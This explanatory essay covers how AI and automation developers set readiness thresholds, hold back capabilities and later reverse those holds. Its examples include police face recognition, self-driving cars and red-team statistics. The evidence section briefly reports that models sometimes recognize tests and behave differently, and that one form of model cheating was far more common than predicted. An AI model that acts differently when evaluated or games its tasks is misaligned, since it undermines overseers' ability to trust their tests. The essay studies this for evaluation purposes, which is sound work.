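# When AI Developers Judge a Capability Not Ready for a Use, and Why They Later Change Their Minds

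## What does it mean to call an AI system "not ready" for a use?

AI developers sometimes decline to offer a capability for a particular use even though it works in the laboratory, and some later change their minds. Axon makes the Taser and is the leading US supplier of police body cameras. In June 2019 it announced that it would not sell cameras with face-matching software, which compares the faces in front of an officer with a list of people the police are looking for. In December 2025 it began a field trial of such cameras in Edmonton, Canada, with up to 50 officers, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, defended both decisions on ethical grounds.

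A capability is what a system can do, and a use is the particular task, place and people for which someone deploys it. Readiness always concerns a use, so a claim that face recognition is "99% accurate" does little to show whether it is ready. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), by eleven outside advisers to Axon, calls such claims meaningless unless someone states whether the camera moves, how far away the face is and how good the light is. The advisers accepted that the technology might do well at comparing a person under arrest with a file of mugshots, but understood that it did badly on body cameras. They also strongly supported a related product, software that detects faces in police footage so that a department can obscure them before releasing the video.

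Amazon also treated uses of the same software differently in June 2020, amid the push for police reform that Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020) described. It suspended police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service, but let anti-trafficking and missing-children organizations keep using it.

The readiness threshold is the standard a system must meet before its developer will deploy it for a given use. A hold is a temporary decision not to offer a capability for a use, and a moratorium is a hold that the developer declares in public. A reversal is a later decision that changes "not ready" to "ready" or back again. Reversals can be partial. Axon moved facial recognition for body-worn cameras from the laboratory to working police officers, which its 2019 decision had kept it from doing, but did not put it on sale. *Exploring the future of responsible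 facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) describes this step as "not a launch."

### Four grounds for a hold

Developers who hold something back usually give one of four reasons, or several together:

- The system errs too often. Axon's board found face recognition "not currently reliable enough" for body cameras, and less reliable for people of color, women and the young.
- The system works well enough for people to misuse it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking, much as OpenAI had held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.
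- The law or oversight around the system is missing. Amazon set its police moratorium at one year in the hope that Congress would use the time to write rules.
- The product is poor. Apple postponed a more personal version of its voice assistant Siri in March 2025, telling the author of Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) that the work would take longer than it had thought.

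A developer's reason for judging a system not ready matters, because fixing one problem can worsen another. Better accuracy reduces errors, but it doesn't address concerns about misuse and may make them more reasonable, since a camera that recognizes everyone correctly is a better surveillance tool than one that often misidentifies people. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* made roughly this case against Axon's plans, arguing that body cameras exist to hold police to account and that face recognition would turn them against the public.

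Axon's board was concerned about error, misuse and missing law. It worried that a police department would buy a tool for one purpose and use it for another, and it refused to endorse any version that customers could fully customize. It also called for legislation, and held that no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open democratic process. Yet its public message centered on error. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, told the New York Times that until the accuracy problem was fixed "we don't need to say another word," a remark repeated in Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. Focusing on error makes agreement easier, since people who disagree about surveillance can still agree that a faulty product should not be used. But a company that later shows better accuracy will seem to have met the board's whole objection when it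 has addressed only the concern about error.

Apple's decision to hold back its voice assistant is simpler to judge because a weak assistant mostly harms Apple and its customers, who can stop using it. A police camera can misidentify people who never chose to use it.

### Errors, and the risk that remains

A face recognition system that searches a watchlist can fail by flagging someone who is not on the list (a false positive) or by missing someone who is (a false negative).

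Suppose that 10,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the list. The system flags nine of the ten (a true positive identification rate of 90%) and wrongly flags ten of the other 9,990 (a false positive identification rate of about 0.1%). The police receive 19 alerts, more than half of them for the wrong person. Because the system classified 9,989 of the 10,000 people correctly, its seller could advertise 99.89% accuracy, even though a camera that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

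A safeguard is a measure around the system that limits harm. In this example, it is a trained reviewer who checks every alert before an officer acts on it. The reviewer rejects eight of the ten false alerts but also, by mistake, one of the nine correct ones. Two innocent people still face a police stop, and two of the ten listed people go unstopped. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place. Here it is those two stops and whatever follows from the two misses.

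The developer could also raise the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system sends an alert. (This is a software setting, separate from the readiness threshold, which is a standard for deployment.) At a stricter setting, the system might flag seven people on the list and only one who isn't. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. Axon's board could imagine good arguments for tolerating extra false positives in a search for a missing person with dementia. For a most-wanted list, it leaned toward fewer false positives, because an alert leads an officer to expect a hostile encounter with someone who may have done nothing. Smith made a similar choice for the Edmonton trial, where Axon tunes the system to avoid wrong identifications even if it misses some people on the list.

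Totals also don't show who bears the errors. If eight of the ten false alerts in the example fell on a minority making up a tenth of the passers-by, the overall false positive rate would be the same, but an innocent member of that group would be about 36 times as likely as anyone else to set off an alert. The board called such disparities a "complete non-starter," regardless of the average error rate.

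### "Not yet" and "never"

Some opponents of a use think that no improvement could make it acceptable. In an open letter to Axon's board, posted on the website of the digital rights group EFF (2018), critics called real-time face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical to deploy." One reason they gave was that the technology will never be perfectly accurate. That is true, but the same argument would rule out relying on eyewitnesses, and the board later observed that one must always ask "compared to what?" Their stronger reason was that such cameras would discourage people from speaking and assembling freely, above all at protests. That objection would apply however accurate the technology became, so it does support rejecting the use permanently.

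Axon's position was less clear. In a statement quoted in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019), Smith ruled out face matching on the cameras "at this time" and promised that the company's AI team would keep evaluating the technology. The board had asked for something that sounds firmer, a commitment not to proceed with developing face matching products. The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, a summary by the New York University center that staffed the board, records that Axon agreed. The board's own conclusion fell between the two. It required, "at the least," far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups, and it would consider whether the use could ever be justified only after the technology had met those conditions. Even then, the board could have rejected the use permanently. Smith's 2025 account of the episode uses both "we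 said no" and "not yet" in a single paragraph.

Other companies left out a date, a condition, or both. Amazon's moratorium had an end date but no condition that Congress or anyone else had to meet by then. Microsoft set a condition without a date. Its president, Brad Smith, had no plans to sell face recognition to police until there was a national law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, gave neither a date nor a condition. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that the company told the Associated Press it could add face recognition to its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. It did not rule out doing so in future.

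Some of this vagueness is probably honest, since a developer may not know whether better engineering will resolve its doubts. It is also convenient, because "at this time" reassures people who want a ban without ruling out later sales to interested customers.

Even an unqualified refusal is a policy that a company can change. In 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company would "not pursue" AI for weapons. The wording reproduced in Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* has no qualifier such as "at this time". Google withdrew the pledge in February 2025.

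### What can change between the two decisions

Five things can change before a developer reverses a hold: the system, its safeguards or permitted scope, the evidence, the surrounding law and oversight, or the standard itself. A change improves safety only if it lowers the residual risk of the use, and several of these changes can allow a release without lowering that risk.

Siri is an example of a change in the system. In June 2025, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that the work needed more time to reach "our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, said that Apple had rebuilt the assistant from the ground up (Christoffel, 2026). Apple began releasing the result, Siri AI, on September 14 (Apple, 2026). A better system is the most direct way to address concerns about error or poor quality, but it may do nothing to address concerns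 about misuse.

The safeguards and permitted scope of an AI system can change while its software stays the same. During the Edmonton trial, officers do not learn of a match while on patrol; staff analyze the results afterwards at the station. A false alert under those rules is far less likely to lead to a wrongful stop than one on a live system. The risk stays lower only while the restriction is in place, and the Edmonton police already talk of a future version that would warn officers of a dangerous person nearby.

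Better evidence about a system is easy to confuse with an improvement in the system. A developer that held a system back because its tests were thin might run better tests, find few errors and release the system unchanged. The risk is the same as before, but the developer has better grounds for accepting it. This can be a good reason to reverse a hold, provided the evidence exists and other people can examine it. Smith wrote in 2025 that face recognition had become "significantly more accurate." He supported Axon's return to it with polling on public attitudes but gave no error rates. Friedman, by then a former chair of the board, asked Axon to disclose its evaluations.

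Law and oversight can become stricter or looser. Amazon was waiting for Congress to add rules, and Smith cited clearer oversight among his reasons for resuming. Enforced restrictions on a use can lower its risk. But a legislature can also open a market by repealing a restriction, and a developer could then truthfully say that the law had become clearer.

A developer may also change its judgment because it has changed its standard. Google justified dropping its weapons pledge by citing the need to support the national security of democracies, which is an argument about what the company should be willing to do, not a finding that AI weapons had become less dangerous. AFP's report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show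 why Google acted. A developer may have good reasons to relax a standard, for instance if the old one ignored the harm done by waiting, but relaxing it doesn't make the system itself any safer.

For the same reasons, a reversal does not prove the first judgment wrong. "Not ready" describes a system on the evidence available at the time, so if face recognition was unreliable in 2019 and reliable in 2025, Axon could have been right both times. A hold can be sound even if later tests show that the system would have been safe all along, because the developer could not have known that without them. The two decisions conflict only if the developer changed its standard. If nothing else changed, it applied the wrong standard on one of the two occasions, but the reversal alone does not show which.

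### Cases from 2019 to 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2, and releases it that November.
- June 2019: Axon declines to put face matching on body cameras. Its Edmonton trial begins in December 2025.
- June 2020: Amazon suspends police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft makes sales to police wait for a national law.
- October 2020: Waymo opens rides with no human driver to the public in Phoenix.
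- October 2023: Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, takes its driverless cars off the road.
- February 2025: Google drops its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance.
- April 2026: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations.

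## How is a readiness threshold chosen?

Choosing a readiness threshold means deciding what to measure and how much of it is enough. The simplest option is a fixed error rate. Virginia lets police use face recognition only if the software has achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% in a federal test. Outsiders can check a number like that, but it doesn't reflect the scale of the use or its value. In the earlier watchlist example, where the false positive rate was 0.1%, scanning a million passers-by would produce about a thousand false alerts, perhaps more than a police force could check by hand.

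### The careful and competent driver

Britain bases its safety standard for self-driving cars on human drivers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles designed to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The transport secretary must consider these principles when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

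Some people the department consulted thought this standard was too low for machines that never tire. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark. It also expected a higher standard to delay cars that might save lives.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce meaningful statistics, collision rates vary by type of road, and the data becomes available only after the cars are already driving. The draft instead describes behavior expected of a car, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department assumes that cars that drive like careful people will be as safe as careful people. That is plausible, but a machine can also fail in ways that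 no careful person would. The main check on the assumption is the annual review of the fleet that the Act requires. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

A developer can also combine several tests, as Waymo does with the twelve criteria it applies before removing the human driver.

### Capability levels and marginal risk

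With general-purpose AI models, the worry is often that the system can do too much, so some developers set a capability level above which a model needs stronger safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were well short of the threshold, or if they had passed it and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones.

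The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 keeps capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to filter users' requests and the model's answers, vet users who need an exemption, and continually try to break its own protections.

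It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached such a level. Another threshold concerns AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify that it meant the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Two months earlier, it had written that concluding its newest model had not reached an older version of this threshold required more subjective judgment than it would like.

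A capability threshold determines when a model needs safeguards, but a developer must also decide whether the safeguards are good enough. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. This is a test of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a model gives dangerous instructions that are also in any library, its marginal risk is low.

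The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model may let people do much more than they could with a search engine, but almost nothing more than they could with a competitor's model.

### When waiting pays

All of these thresholds involve a judgment about delay. Waiting may make a system safer, but in the meantime people go without whatever good it would have done. A developer should wait if the expected harm that the delay avoids is greater than the benefit lost. Suppose that a release would bring a benefit *b* each month and might cause a harm *H*, and that a delay of *t* months would cut the probability of that harm from *p₀* to *pₜ*. Waiting pays when

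(*p₀* − *pₜ*) × *H* > *b* × *t*

In an invented example, the benefit is 1 unit a month and the harm, if it happens, is 100 units. The probability of harm is 10% today, 4% after three months of further work and 3% after six.

| Release | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Benefit lost by waiting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After three months | 4% | 4 | 3 | 7 |
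| After six months | 3% | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Waiting three months prevents 6 units of expected harm and gives up 3 units of benefit, so the delay is worthwhile. Waiting another three months would prevent only 1 more unit of harm and give up another 3 units of benefit, so the developer should release the system after the first three months.

The 4% threshold is specific to this example. Here, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than one percentage point a month. It falls by two points a month at first and then by a third of a point. If the engineers could not reduce the 10% risk, waiting longer would gain nothing.

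They should still release the system only if its benefit over its whole life exceeds the expected harm. The rule determines only when to release a product that meets this condition. If a product has a 10% risk and would be obsolete in eight months, it would bring 8 units of benefit and 10 of expected harm, so it should not be released.

Developers have only rough estimates of these quantities. The sum also gives a small chance of an enormous harm the same weight as a certain but modest harm. Many people would reject this when the enormous harm is an irreversible catastrophe.

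### What a rival's release changes

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival releases the same capability, and that four out of five people who would have misused the developer's product can use the rival's instead. The marginal risk of the developer's own release falls to a fifth of what it was, which is 2% today and 0.8% after three months. Waiting three months then avoids 1.2 units of harm instead of 6. If waiting still loses 3 units of benefit, the developer should release at once.

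But the benefit lost by waiting has probably shrunk too. If four out of five customers can also get what they need from the rival, the public loses only 0.6 units during the three months, and waiting is again the better choice. A rival's release favors an earlier date only if it replaces more of the harm than of the benefit. The developer still loses sales when customers go to the rival, however well the rival serves them. A company that counts its revenue as the benefit will therefore conclude too readily that a rival's release justifies its own.

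Marginal risk is reasonable to measure, because holding back a tool that everyone can already get protects nobody and may deprive defenders of something attackers have. The argument works better for misuse than for error, though. A criminal who already has one good hacking tool gains little from a second, but a second fleet of unreliable cars causes more crashes, except where it replaces trips people would have made in equally unreliable cars.

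The argument can also justify a series of releases that nobody would have accepted as a whole. If ten companies each add half a percentage point to the risk of a disaster, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they add about five points. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next company's calculation. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic gave up an earlier commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its rivals did, reasoning that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace.

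### The case for cars that are only slightly safer

The best-known attempt to calculate the harm caused by waiting is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy institute. It compares allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their computer model estimated road deaths in each future year with and without automated cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the user supplies the assumptions, including how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, and how much more people drive as a result.

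The researchers ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

- Cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of the miles Americans drive after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.
- Regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. People trust them sooner, so they reach 80% of miles after 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

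In this comparison, waiting led to about 520,000 more deaths. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths in any scenario; at best the totals were similar, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

The first cars account for very few of the extra lives saved. If cars that were 10% safer drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent fewer than 200 of the roughly 37,000 US road deaths in a year. Most of the extra lives are saved later, because drivers replace their cars slowly and an early start puts more safe cars on the road in the 2040s and 2050s. The case for selling slightly safer cars therefore depends mostly on a forecast that they will become much safer and that people will buy them.

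### Objections and replies

#### Doubtful forecasts

Kalra and Groves expected cars to learn mainly by driving, so that a small test fleet would improve slowly. They found that waiting might cause no additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, but they judged this implausible. Such improvement now looks less implausible. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so Waymo achieved this with a tiny fleet. Its cars are taxis that the company maintains and runs in chosen cities, which is easier than selling a car that works anywhere. The result still weakens the claim that developers must deploy widely to learn, but it doesn't affect the point about slow adoption.

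Waymo's results also allow a better argument for faster deployment that relies less on forecasts. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to keep withholding it.

More fundamentally, the 10% policy assumes regulators can recognize a car that is 10% safer. Koopman and Widen (2024) doubt that they can in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so a car that keeps to safer roads will look safe compared with the statewide average. The average human also drives an older car with fewer safety features, so a new automated car might owe its whole advantage to automatic emergency braking and be even safer with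 a person driving it. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car had reached a given level of safety. The researchers responded to uncertainty by noting that early deployment did well across all 500 scenarios, but every scenario assumes the first cars really are safer than people.

#### Public backlash

People may not accept self-driving cars that are only a little safer than human drivers. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked people in China and South Korea how acceptable they would find various rates of death on the road, asking some about human drivers and others about self-driving cars. The answers implied that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. The researchers warned that a policy like the one Kalra and Groves examined could backfire, because early crashes would put people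 off the cars.

Surveys like this probably exaggerate what people will refuse in practice. The death rate that half of the South Korean respondents would accept from ordinary cars was about an eighth of the country's actual rate, yet South Koreans still drive. But a good safety record is not enough to make people trust a technology. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) contrasts Waymo's claim of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes with a survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one.

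Kalra and Groves took the danger of a backlash seriously. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Groves's fear that deaths might put the technology "on ice for 20 years." But a freeze from 2020 to 2040 would lose about as many lives as waiting until 2040 does in the second RAND scenario. Fear of a backlash is therefore a good reason to wait a few years, if that would make a freeze much less likely, but a poor reason to wait twenty. The researchers took a similar view. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes a passage in which they allowed that a 10% improvement might be too permissive and suggested that "a middle ground" could save the most lives.

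#### Uneven harm

A self-driving car can reduce total deaths while shifting risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen cite another researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but the public might well reject it. They also object to putting current road users in extra danger to make future ones safer. This second objection applies to cars that are at first less safe than human drivers, either overall or for some group, but it has little force against a car that is safer for everyone from the first day.

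One answer is to add a condition to the threshold. Under Britain's draft principles, self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users." Koopman and Widen favor limits of this kind but concede that such limits may reduce the total safety benefit. If a car is held back until engineers make it safe for cyclists, people die in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Whether to accept those deaths in order to protect cyclists is a moral question that can't be settled by modeling road deaths.

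### Who bears the risk

People can agree on every probability and still want different thresholds. In the invented example above, the best time to release was after three months, at a 4% risk. If the developer receives the whole benefit as revenue but would pay for only a quarter of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, then waiting three months reduces its expected cost by 1.5 units but loses it 3 units of revenue. It therefore prefers to release now, at a 10% risk. A passer-by who will never use the product loses nothing from the delay and would rather wait the full six months, or longer if the risk kept falling.

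A developer can also be more cautious than the people who would use its product. A company that fears a scandal, for example, may release self-driving cars later than a blind person who cannot drive would like. But many of the people at risk from police cameras and self-driving cars are neither customers nor shareholders.

Even a public body may not answer to the people most affected. Wolmar (2026) complains in *London is the big test for driverless cars* that central government, not the city's transport authority, sets the timetable for driverless cars in London. The criteria in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) include congestion, accessibility and access for the emergency services as well as road danger. A national safety test could pass a car that does badly on several of these criteria.

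Liability can narrow the gap. Koopman and Widen want the manufacturer to be liable for a computer driver's negligence as a human driver would be, no matter how good the fleet's overall record is. If the developer in the example had to pay for all 100 units of harm, its calculation would match the public's, and it would wait the three months. Liability works only for harms a company could afford to pay for, which excludes the catastrophes that AI developers' safety policies are meant to prevent. For those, Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate.

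## How much evidence does it take to show that a system is ready?

The simplest evidence that a system fails less than once in a given number of miles or requests is a run of trials without a failure. The rarer the claimed failures, the longer the run must be.

### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose that a system fails with probability *R* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᴿⁿ when *R* is small. A tester who wants confidence *C* needs a run so long that a system failing at rate *R* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of completing it. Setting e⁻ᴿⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

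*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the system fails no more than once in a thousand.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would need six weeks (Kalra, 2016, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*), but a company would have to decide to put that many cars on the road before it had the evidence.

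That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars kill 20% fewer people than human drivers do, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Groves later proposed a 10% improvement as a possible threshold. Detecting that by the same method would take about 51 billion miles, or more than 2,000 years for the hundred cars, so a regulator that adopted the threshold could not check it by test driving.

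A 95% confidence level means that cars with a worse death rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that these cars have a 95% chance of being safe. How much confidence to demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, a level that would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the standard from the stakes, so a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay should want evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100.

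The formula also leaves out everything the engineers knew before the cars went on the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how such knowledge changes the mileage required. If design checks already justify 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million clean miles are enough. If they justify only 10% confidence, the cars need 476 million, well above RAND's figure. Using prior evidence is reasonable, but a developer eager to launch has a motive to overstate it.

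### Commoner events and software updates

Counting more common events takes fewer miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so showing that a system matches those rates takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. Bishop (2016), a safety engineer, suggested counting crashes for this reason in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report. Seat belts and air bags would still keep most crashes from being fatal.

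But a machine's crashes may not resemble a person's. A car that never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at night would have a low crash rate and still have a high death rate. Human crash rates are also uncertain, since the true rate may be about twice the reported one. Waymo's study of 56.7 million driverless miles was large enough to compare serious-injury crashes but not deaths, because at the 2013 human rate that distance would produce less than one death.

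All these counts assume that the system stays the same. Strictly, a software update creates a new system with no miles behind it. Zhao and colleagues asked how far an old version's record can carry over, starting from the 69 million clean miles above:

- If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
- If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million.
- If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

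The last figure is more than double what the old version needed, because the strong prior case for the old design does not cover the new one. The researchers apply the same calculation to an unchanged car that is moved to another city.

### A thousand hours of failed attacks

The formula also works in reverse. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation is slightly too high for small samples. For no events in 20 trials, the rule gives 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an exact limit of 13.9%.

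Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours trying to make an AI model help with a weapon, and never succeed. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at three per 1,000 hours. If people attacked the released model for 100,000 hours, the test result would be compatible with as many as 300 successes.

Even this bound holds only if each hour is an independent sample of what real attackers will do. Testers learn from each failed attempt, so their hours are not independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If ten testers worked separately for 100 hours each, *n* is 10, and up to 26% of such campaigns might succeed. Real attackers also copy each other, so one person's discovery can quickly raise everyone's success rate.

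Lists of written prompts have a similar weakness, because many of the prompts are variations on a template. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. A list of 520 such prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. A model that refuses every dangerous request in English may answer in another language, and testing more English prompts would not reveal this. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary chat, so the gap does not show how well the prompts represent real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

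Skilled testing can make up for a small number of tests. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand replies, it would take roughly 4,400 standard prompts to reduce the odds as much. But a developer can make this calculation only if it knows the team's success rate, which it could measure by having the team attack a model with known weaknesses. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report that rate.

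A model that refuses a request once may answer it on the thousandth attempt, so a small test can miss failures that appear at scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts to a larger release. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their method assumes that attackers do not adapt and that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones.

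A developer also has to decide when to stop testing. One that checks the figures every day and stops as soon as they look good will stop too early more often than its stated confidence allows. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. It limits the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before, but not how bad that failure could be.

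### What each kind of evidence can miss

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory benchmark | Performance on a fixed set of cases, at low cost | Cases that nobody thought to include |
| Simulation | Behavior in many realistic situations, without harm | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Silent running beside humans | Accuracy on real cases as they arrive | How people act on the output |
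| Small pilot | Effects on real users and their work | Rare failures, and other kinds of user |
| Records after release | Rare failures at full scale | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
| Independent audit | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claim | Whatever the auditor cannot see |

Another problem with benchmarks is that AI models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to avoid this by replaying real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted the bad replies and compared the results with what happened after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in all.

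When the frequency of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the categories that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. One form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7. The method also needs records of similar use, and a developer reconsidering a use it has always refused may have none.

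Silent running tests a system on real cases without the danger of anyone acting on its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial in which radiologists could not see the software's output, so its mistakes could not affect patients. This also meant the trial could not show whether radiologists would trust the software too much. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent running also cannot directly show whether such tools save doctors time. Similarly, Axon's Edmonton trial can measure how often the cameras identify people correctly, but not what officers do when alerted that the person in front of them is wanted.

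Aviation offers a precedent for small trial deployments. A type of airliner may make only about a thousand test flights before approval, while a successful type may make a hundred million flights or more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators need confidence only in the first six months or so of operation, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then provide evidence for a larger fleet over the next six months. Staged release of AI systems relies on the same reasoning, which works only if the early stages resemble the later ones.

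*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. How much developers can learn from these failures depends on the quality of their records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that count a car's errors without separating missed hazards from false alarms, and finds that such logs can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to be cautious. Detailed logs also leave gaps. If a car brakes and no collision follows, the log doesn't show whether it needed to brake.

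Auditors depend on what developers record and share. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. The conversations most useful to auditors are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually cannot share them. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on a public collection of chats were weaker than those based on OpenAI's own data, but still useful.

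### "No misuse seen so far"

A developer that has given a model to a few customers may report that it has seen no misuse. If 1,000 people have access and the developer's monitoring would catch one misuser in five, finding none is like finding none among 200 perfectly monitored people, so up to 1.5% of users could be misusing the model. Among a million users, that would be 15,000 people. If the monitoring could not detect misuse at all, finding none would be no evidence that misuse is rare.

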